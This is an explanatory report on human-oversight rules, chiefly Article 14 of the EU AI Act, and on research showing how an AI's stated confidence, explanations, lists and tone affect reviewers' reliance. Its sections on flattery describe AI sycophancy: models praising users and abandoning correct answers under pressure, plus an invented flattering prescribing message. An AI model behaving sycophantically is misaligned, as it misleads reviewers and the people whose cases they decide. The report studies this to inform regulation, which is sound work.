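# Human oversight rules and the way AI systems present their answers

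## What do oversight rules regulate, and what is communication style?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. Many governments now write it into law. An *oversight mandate* is a law, rule or piece of official guidance that relies on a person to review, correct or stop an AI system. That person, the *reviewer*, decides whether to accept, change or reject an output, and may be a doctor, loan officer or caseworker. The *provider* is the organisation that makes the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a bank.

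Reviewers seldom see how a system reached its answer. They see a score, a coloured flag or a paragraph of advice, and the same advice can read as an order or a suggestion. A mandate could regulate how answers are presented, or it could regulate only the reviewer. The difference matters because even a well-trained reviewer with full authority has to work from what is on the screen.

### Why legislators rely on human review

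In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that laws requiring a person to oversee software are popular because they seem to combine the software's accuracy and consistency with a human official's attention to the particular case. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on the use of algorithms by governments. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, mostly on the model of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

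The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the same idea when it let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of another arrest, as long as they use their own discretion in weighing it for each defendant.

None of the seven documents defines "meaningful", but Green finds three recurring elements in them. The reviewer must be able to overrule the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh other information instead of depending on the output. None of these elements directly concerns how the system words a recommendation, although the calls for explanations are closely related.

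Green thinks the hope is mostly misplaced. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Green also cites contrary evidence that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But Green concludes from the research as a whole that people oversee algorithms badly, so mandates give "a false sense of security".

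The EU has since adopted its AI Act, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Those duties do not apply yet. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending regulation postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Effective oversight requires more than having a person present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the GDPR's rule, which a person might formally satisfy by rubber-stamping each decision.

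The definition of effective oversight is still under discussion. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure it by the reduction in harm and describe increasingly demanding ways to achieve that. These range from a person taking over when the system fails to a person intervening on wrong outputs and trusting right ones so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The paper suggests that telling the reviewer how uncertain the system is may be a prerequisite, so oversight would then depend on more than the reviewer's qualifications.

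### Automation bias and reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The idea came from cockpit research. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared paper and electronic checklists in a simulated engine shutdown. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the classic definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

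The bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice, as the pilots did with the healthy engine. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, when the autopilot gives no alert, the pilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and all but one followed it at least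 once.

Students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. So people can underrate a system when asked about it and still follow its wrong answers.

The same pattern appears in medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students a simulated prescribing system with *clinical decision support* (CDS), software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Each scenario contained one prescribing error. Students missed it 49.1% of the time without support and 8.3% of the time with correct alerts. When the software missed the error and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the error 77.8% of the time and withheld the safe drug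 64.3% of the time, even though they had been told to double-check with a reference book built into the system.

The reason people do this is unsettled, and it affects what a rule could fix. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and defer to the machine anyway. A prompt to check the chart might help with the weak form, but it would do little for someone who has read the chart and still trusts the computer more.

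Automation bias is a tendency, so a single acceptance cannot establish it. For single decisions, *over-reliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. The students in the prescribing experiment showed under-reliance when they overrode a correct alert and prescribed the harmful drug. An acceptance rate alone cannot show either one. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, cites an audit in which Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that the tool was good or that officers no longer judged for themselves, and telling which would require knowing how often the tool was right.

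Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may also cause the opposite error: reviewers may discount sound outputs, which could harm the deployer and the people whose cases the reviewers decide.

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If software labels a hundred answers "90% sure", about ninety of them should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a system that is right only 60% of the time is still well calibrated if it states 60% confidence. Researchers also speak of calibrated *trust*, meaning that the user relies on the system about as much as its performance warrants. Users may trust a well-calibrated system far too much if it shows its 60% confidence in small grey type under a bold instruction.

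### The parts of communication style

The alerts in the prescribing experiment had a fixed format, a generic warning followed by details. A language model writes new advice each time, and it can sound confident, friendly or thorough in ways that an alert box cannot. Automation bias occurs with language models too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed this bias in their diagnostic reasoning.

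*Communication style* is how an output is presented, as distinct from what it recommends. Its most discussed part is *stated confidence*, the degree of certainty expressed or implied in the output. Percentages and words like "clearly" or "possibly" express a level of confidence. An instruction with no qualifier implies considerable confidence.

An AI system can also present one answer or several. A single recommendation leaves the reviewer to accept or reject it, while a list lets them compare options. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, for the finding that automation bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis. The length and detail of an answer also matter. A long explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but the reviewer may also take it as evidence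 that somebody has already checked the answer.

Tone covers warmth, deference and praise. It overlaps with *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Human-like manner is the use of a name, the first person, or phrases such as "I was worried about this one", which make software sound like a colleague. Visual design is also part of communication style. The EDPS notes that even the colours of a display can make an operator more likely to accept a decision hastily.

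An invented case shows how much can vary while the facts stay put. A 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a bladder infection. Her doctor enters an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. The software recommends nitrofurantoin instead, with fosfomycin as second choice. Nitrofurantoin requires adequate kidney function, and there is no recent kidney test on file. Here is a terse version:

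> Replace with nitrofurantoin. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises bleeding risk with warfarin. Second choice: fosfomycin. Kidney test (required for nitrofurantoin): none recent.

This invites the doctor to click "accept". The instruction comes first, and the missing test sits at the end like a form field that nobody filled in. A more tentative version puts the gap next to the recommendation it affects:

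> Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises bleeding risk with warfarin. Nitrofurantoin is probably the better choice, but it requires adequate kidney function, and no recent test is on file. Fosfomycin is the second choice.

Here the natural next step is to find or order a kidney test, or to compare the two drugs. The last version is chatty:

> Good call treating this today, Doctor! I'd just swap in nitrofurantoin, as I suspect you were about to, since trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises bleeding risk with warfarin. Fosfomycin is my runner-up. I couldn't find a recent kidney test, which nitrofurantoin requires, but you know her best.

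This version encourages the doctor to agree by presenting the change of drug as the doctor's own idea, and to fill in the missing information from memory. Experiments are needed to show whether real doctors respond to any of the versions as their wording encourages them to. The tentative version may not be the best. It takes extra time even if the patient's kidneys are fine, and if it says "probably" too often, a busy doctor may go back to the original order.

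### Four things a rule can govern

All three messages would satisfy a rule requiring software to disclose its alternatives and missing data. A rule about the doctor's training would not distinguish between them either. It therefore helps to sort the provisions in oversight mandates by what they govern.

| What the rule governs | What it can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Who reviews, with what training and authority | A duty to assign oversight to competent staff |
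| The documentation | What the manual or technical file states about accuracy and limits | Accuracy figures for particular groups of people |
| The content of the output | Which options, unknowns and confidence figures appear with an answer | A confidence score beside each recommendation |
| The manner of the output | Tone, certainty of wording, flattery | A ban on praising the user (hypothetical) |

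The most familiar oversight rules apply to the reviewer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An EDPS checklist on human intervention (2026) also calls for training, and for organisations to define oversight clearly and document it properly.

The same number can serve different purposes in documentation and in content. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the AI Act's technical documentation includes a system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups. A hospital's purchasing team may study those figures closely. The doctor with the warfarin patient has probably never seen them, and an average is of little use in judging that patient's case anyway. The EDPS recommends showing a confidence score on the screen, where the doctor can see it while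 making the decision.

An AI system's expression of confidence can be a matter of content or manner. A stated confidence of 60% is content and the word "clearly" is manner, so a system could follow a rule that requires the figure and still print "clearly" next to it. The order of the options and the emphasis on one of them are also manner, even where a rule fixes which options must appear.

The sorting also shows who has to act. The deployer controls training, workload and authority. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. They also list the way an interface presents information among the suspected causes of automation bias. A hospital, for example, can train its doctors to distrust a cheerful tone but may be unable to turn it off.

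Sycophancy is the hardest to classify because it can affect either the style or the content of an answer. The praise in the chatty message is only style, since the recommendation stayed the same. If the software had dropped its warning because the doctor had already chosen the drug, the advice itself would have changed, and a rule about tone would not have covered that change.

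## Does the way an AI presents its answer change what people accept?

The three warfarin messages contain the same advice, so if doctors treated them differently, the presentation would be the reason. Researchers have tested for this effect by giving different groups the same AI answer in different forms. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and most tasks were questions with a known right answer.

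A change in presentation can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, or the reverse. Oversight clearly improves when people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a language model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. To measure readers' confidence, they showed 301 people in the US exam or trivia questions with the model's answers and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

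With ordinary explanations, readers overestimated how often the models were right and were bad at spotting errors. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

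In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step, for all three models tested. The prompts changed more than the opening words, though. In an unsure answer about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 also gave a reason for doubt, and readers may have responded to that reason.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they had nothing better to replace it with, whereas a doctor who reads "probably" can order a kidney test.

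*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test, which changed only the opening words of the answers. The researchers gave 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of "Yes" or "No". Everyone could search the web.

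People in this group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% against 63.9%. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, where they answered 47.8% correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group without hedges. The two groups did about equally well on the rest. An impersonal version ("There is uncertainty, but it seems") had smaller, statistically insignificant effects. People with no AI scored 74.2%, so hedging at best offset the harm from using this AI, which got half the questions wrong.

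Hedging also lowered participants' accuracy when the AI was right. In the impersonal group, they answered 94.8% of these questions correctly when the AI didn't hedge, but 83.1% when it did. The researchers had attached the hedges at random, so the phrase itself caused this under-reliance. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points when the AI was right, but it made people less willing to use the system.

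Participants also disagreed about what a hedge meant. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought the AI had trouble with that particular question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful, and a reader who thinks that has little reason to check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research.

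In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested hedges that, unlike those in that experiment, were related to whether the answer was right. They showed 210 UK participants recordings of a puzzle game in which a player describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it. Participants took the player's role and chose whether to accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

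| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model itself was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

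With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because participants could compare the piece with the one the player had asked for. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, almost as much as showing participants the board, but only someone who already knows which moves are wrong can place hedges this way.

A real product would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty to decide which moves to hedge. When the researchers did this, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. The wording of the hedges was unchanged, but people accepted more wrong moves and fewer right ones than with the well-placed hedges. When a right move was hedged by mistake, 49% of participants accepted it, compared with 87% when it had only a description. That drop is based on just 13 moves, and the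 drop across all right moves was not statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. Still, both sets of hedges would satisfy a rule that required hedging words.

Newer models rarely express uncertainty unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the game from images, clarifying questions appeared in 17% of GPT-5's turns and 6% of GPT-5.5's, and hedges appeared in fewer than 1% of turns for every model they tested.

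Stating an AI's confidence in numbers has a similar limitation to stating it in words. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which confidence scores led people to follow high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. Their decisions did not improve, because they did poorly on the same cases as the AI.

An AI's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed the AI's and stayed high after the AI was gone. A reviewer who feels sure may see less reason to check the file or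 ask a colleague.

### Length, explanations and sources

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Readers were more confident in the answer when the text was longer, seemingly because they treated length itself as evidence, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

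Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated explanations from sources. Their 308 US participants answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. An explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

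The explanations also discouraged questions. About 28% of people wanted to ask a follow-up after reading one, compared with 65 to 71% of those who saw only the answer. Whether Theta was right made little difference. This is a bad sign for oversight, since asking questions is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Links to sources worked better. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. When wrong answers came with both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, close to the figure for wrong answers with neither. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and some took the presence of links as a sign of quality. The experiment used real, relevant links, so it did not test the effect of invented ones.

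Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

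Explanations have had mixed effects on the performance of clinicians who use AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies of these effects. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

Some medical studies test explanations that are unlike a chatbot's fluent paragraphs. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the explanation showed which variables had influenced the suggested prescription. Adding this explanation to the suggestion did not significantly increase adherence, and several participants found the variables physiologically implausible. This result may not apply to a language model, which can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

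### One answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how the format of AI advice affects professionals' diagnoses. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

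Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list brought a significant gain. The list looked especially harmful when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. Radiologists who saw the list followed that choice in 63% of cases if the justification was sound and 80% if the justification was also wrong, compared with 25 to 31% for the other two formats.

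This is surprising because Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about aids that recommend a specific action suggests that several options would be safer than one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may see five named diagnoses as a complete set and stop looking for others. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the list and the reasoning were about equally long.

But GPT-4's answers also changed with the format. Its accuracy on the 20 cases ranged from 65% for its first choice on the list to 80% when it reasoned step by step, and it did not get all the same cases wrong in each format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

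GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. The doctors would therefore have scored higher on these cases by following its answers than by reviewing them, so a presentation could have raised their scores without improving their review, just by making them accept more of GPT-4's answers.

### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy can change an answer's content as well as its tone, so Naveed and Fain (2026) measured the model's accuracy and users' reactions separately in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using GPT-5.4-mini.

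The researchers wrote instructions for three versions of the model: one that put accuracy before agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. A fourth version had no such instructions. They asked each version factual questions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without these instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

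Effects on people were much harder to find. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. In another, 198 participants revised two emails using feedback from one of the versions. The version used had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the quality of the final emails. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the unmodified model. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the other three.

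These null results are weak evidence that flattery is harmless. With about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed modest effects. A discussion of the four-day working week has no right answer, so it cannot reveal over-reliance.

Other experiments did find effects on judgement, including two cited by Naveed and Fain. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This gives providers a commercial reason to keep sycophancy, even though it can make answers worse.

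Naveed and Fain's versions differed in their arguments as well as their wording, so their studies cannot isolate the effect of adding praise to unchanged advice, as in the chatty warfarin message. Experiments on warmth come closer, and suggest that a friendly manner has little effect by itself. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI was and how closely it tailored the conversation to the user. In all four conditions, 38 to 44% of participants switched from approving an expert's opinion to rejecting it after talking to the AI.

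*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that trust depended mainly on how competent the model was. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust almost four times as much as doing the same with warmth, and increasing warmth beyond a medium level had no detectable effect. However, the study measured ratings of trust, and someone can trust a system more without accepting more of its errors.

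### How far the results carry over to trained reviewers

There is strong evidence that stated confidence changes how much lay readers believe an answer, since several research groups found this with different models and tasks. The evidence on length and explanations is also fairly good. The evidence covered here on lists is weak because it comes from one experiment with a handful of wrong answers, and the evidence on warmth suggests a small effect at most. Sycophantic instructions clearly make a model less accurate under pressure, but their effect on users' judgement varies between studies.

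*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly. The best-supported finding about style therefore still needs a direct test on the clinicians whom medical oversight relies on.

Wrong advice can mislead experts too. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers did not vary the wording of the suggestions, so the experiment shows over-reliance but not whether a different presentation would reduce it.

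Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* relied too little on the AI. They adopted its advice in only 10% of cases where it was right and their own first diagnosis was wrong, and kept their own diagnosis in 86% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. More hedging from the AI might help an inexperienced radiologist who follows every suggestion, but it would give these dermatologists another reason to ignore good advice.

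Professionals may also respond to different cues. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, annotations on the images barely changed doctors' confidence in their diagnoses. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a person.

All of these professionals are clinicians, and other reviewers work under different conditions. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which people's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on stated confidence. A radiologist can sometimes learn from a biopsy whether the AI was right. A loan officer who turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so the AI's stated confidence may have more influence on the loan officer.

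## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, and it mentions the interface and automation bias. It does not mention tone, stated confidence or the number of options in an answer. Whether it covers these aspects of presentation depends on what a provider must do to make oversight "effective", and the text supports two quite different answers.

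### Scope and dates

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission expects 5 to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will make the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification. However, an exception in Article 6(3) does rely on human review. It lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider makes this judgment itself and must document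 it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. A provider that misjudges the risk will treat the system as exempt from Article 14, including the paragraph on automation bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Article 14 duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

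The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. It did weaken a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures that support this understanding.

### The duties, paragraph by paragraph

Sorted by what they govern, the duties in Article 14 look like this:

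| Provision | Duty | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system, including its interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively | Content of the output, and arguably its manner |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Nothing directly, since it states the purpose |
| 14(3) | Build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer, or both | Any of the four, depending on the measure |
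| 14(4)(a) | Enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits and to monitor it | Documentation, and content where the screen shows problems |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias | The reviewer, and possibly the manner of the output |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly | Documentation and content, and arguably manner |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable reviewers to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | The reviewer's powers |
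| 14(4)(e) | Enable reviewers to intervene or stop the system safely | The reviewer's powers |
| 14(5) | Have two people confirm each remote biometric identification | The reviewer |

Much of Article 14 concerns what reviewers know and what they may do, and its history helps explain why. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the oversight duty to an expert group's ethics guidelines and the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The White Paper gave four examples of oversight, all concerning when and how a person can step in: approving an output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, monitoring the system live with the ability to switch it off, and building limits into the design. The expert group also wanted to rule out manipulation and deception, which the AI Act covers in its list of banned practices.

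Paragraph 1, the broadest, requires the provider to design and develop the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An override button and a panel that shows which data are missing are clearly such tools. The boundary is harder to draw with a language model, because the reviewer works mostly from the text of the answer. But the duty covers the design of the whole system, and interface tools are only one part of that, so a provider probably could not avoid it by arguing that the text is output and not part of the interface.

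Paragraph 2 extends the purpose of oversight to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A reviewer clicking "accept" without reading is arguably a highly foreseeable example.

Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Neither kind takes priority, but the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider that does not want to redesign its messages could therefore tell a hospital to train its doctors instead, though the provider would still have to satisfy paragraph 1.

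Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (b), which names automation bias, reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on outputs, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Most systems in which communication style matters are of this kind. But a reviewer who is aware of the general tendency may still not know that a particular answer is doubtful. In Skitka's flight experiment, students followed an aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

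The word "remain" suggests that a single warning is not enough. A doctor who read one during training in January may not have it in mind on a night shift in October. If the duty is to keep reviewers aware, on-screen reminders would serve it better than a page in a manual.

Point (c) requires that reviewers can "correctly interpret" the output, and it may be the better basis for a rule on stated confidence. The readers who overestimated the model in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues arguably misinterpreted its output, partly because of its wording. If a system writes "clearly" both when it is 55% sure and when it is 95% sure, its provider would have trouble showing that reviewers could interpret the output correctly. The provider could answer that the manual explains how to read the messages, since point (c) refers to available "interpretation tools and methods" but does not require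 them to be on the screen.

Points (d) and (e), the most concrete, require that reviewers be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. These powers are necessary, but reviewers use them only after they start to doubt the output, and a persuasive message may prevent that doubt.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, so some of the likeliest users may never have to comply. The measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, which is much firmer wording than in paragraph 4, which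 requires only that reviewers "are enabled" to do various things. Paragraph 5 still governs only the reviewers, so both could see the same face beside the same "strong match" label. Experiments are needed to find out whether a second person then catches more errors.

### What Articles 13, 15 and 26 add

In its guide to Article 14, the Spanish AI supervision agency (AESIA (2025)) connects oversight to Article 13, on transparency, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats point (a) of Article 14, on understanding the system's abilities and limits, as the counterpart of Article 13(3)(b), and refers providers to its transparency guide for ways to comply. For Article 15, it expects the provider to supply an interface, with a manual, through which the deployer can monitor accuracy.

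These duties mostly concern documentation and the system's overall performance. In the guide's example of software that proposes welfare payments, officials see how accurately it has predicted which families would fall into social exclusion, but this overall accuracy doesn't show how certain each prediction is for an individual family.

AESIA explains that the technical documentation is meant to let authorities and inspection bodies check whether the system complies. A provider can record in it that accuracy drops for a certain group of patients, even if the system presents its answers about those patients as confidently as its other answers.

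Article 26 requires the deployer to choose qualified reviewers and give them "the necessary support", as Laux and Ruschemeier quote it. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lawyers should read it together with Article 14, so that the deployer would have to enable awareness of the bias as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, which is fair because the text of Article 26 does not compel it. Even on this reading, the deployer's duty would cover training and workload much more naturally than the wording of messages that another company's software generates.

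### Is awareness a notice or a result?

On a narrow reading of point (b), the provider complies by telling reviewers about automation bias. It could add a paragraph to the manual explaining that people tend to over-rely on software, and perhaps repeat it on the login screen. The text supports this reading, since it requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias and sets no standard for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. A notice costs little and is easy to show to an inspector.

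They argue for a broader reading, in which the provider must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. Their main reason is the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If nobody checks whether an awareness measure worked, they say, the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless. The structure of the article supports them, because paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", which makes awareness a means to effective oversight.

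Yet Laux and Ruschemeier also complain that the Act limits measures against automation bias to raising awareness. A lighter workload, for example, can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Their complaint seems to contradict the broad reading, but both can be true if only point (b) is about awareness and paragraph 1 requires whatever else effective oversight takes. This is probably the most defensible form of the broad reading. Under it, a provider's duty to fix a misleading message would come from paragraph 1, and would exist even if the Act had never mentioned automation bias.

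Suppose that the prescribing software in the warfarin example is high-risk, and that tests show doctors accept wrong drugs more often from the chatty version than from the tentative one. On the narrow reading, the provider could sell the chatty version with a warning in the manual. On the broad reading, it would have to change the wording or show that another measure worked equally well, such as asking the doctor to enter a kidney test result before accepting the drug.

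Even the broad reading would create a duty to achieve a result, not a rule about tone. Tone would matter only where someone had shown that it affected the result. There is good evidence that stated confidence does so with lay readers, but very little that warmth does so with clinicians. A provider could reasonably tell a regulator that nobody knows whether a warmer or a more neutral version is safer for clinicians.

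A provider could also respond to the broad reading by displaying doubts about its system's outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that some providers will have incentives to do this, which could lead reviewers to trust the outputs too little. The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows that displaying doubts may achieve little if they appear in the wrong places.

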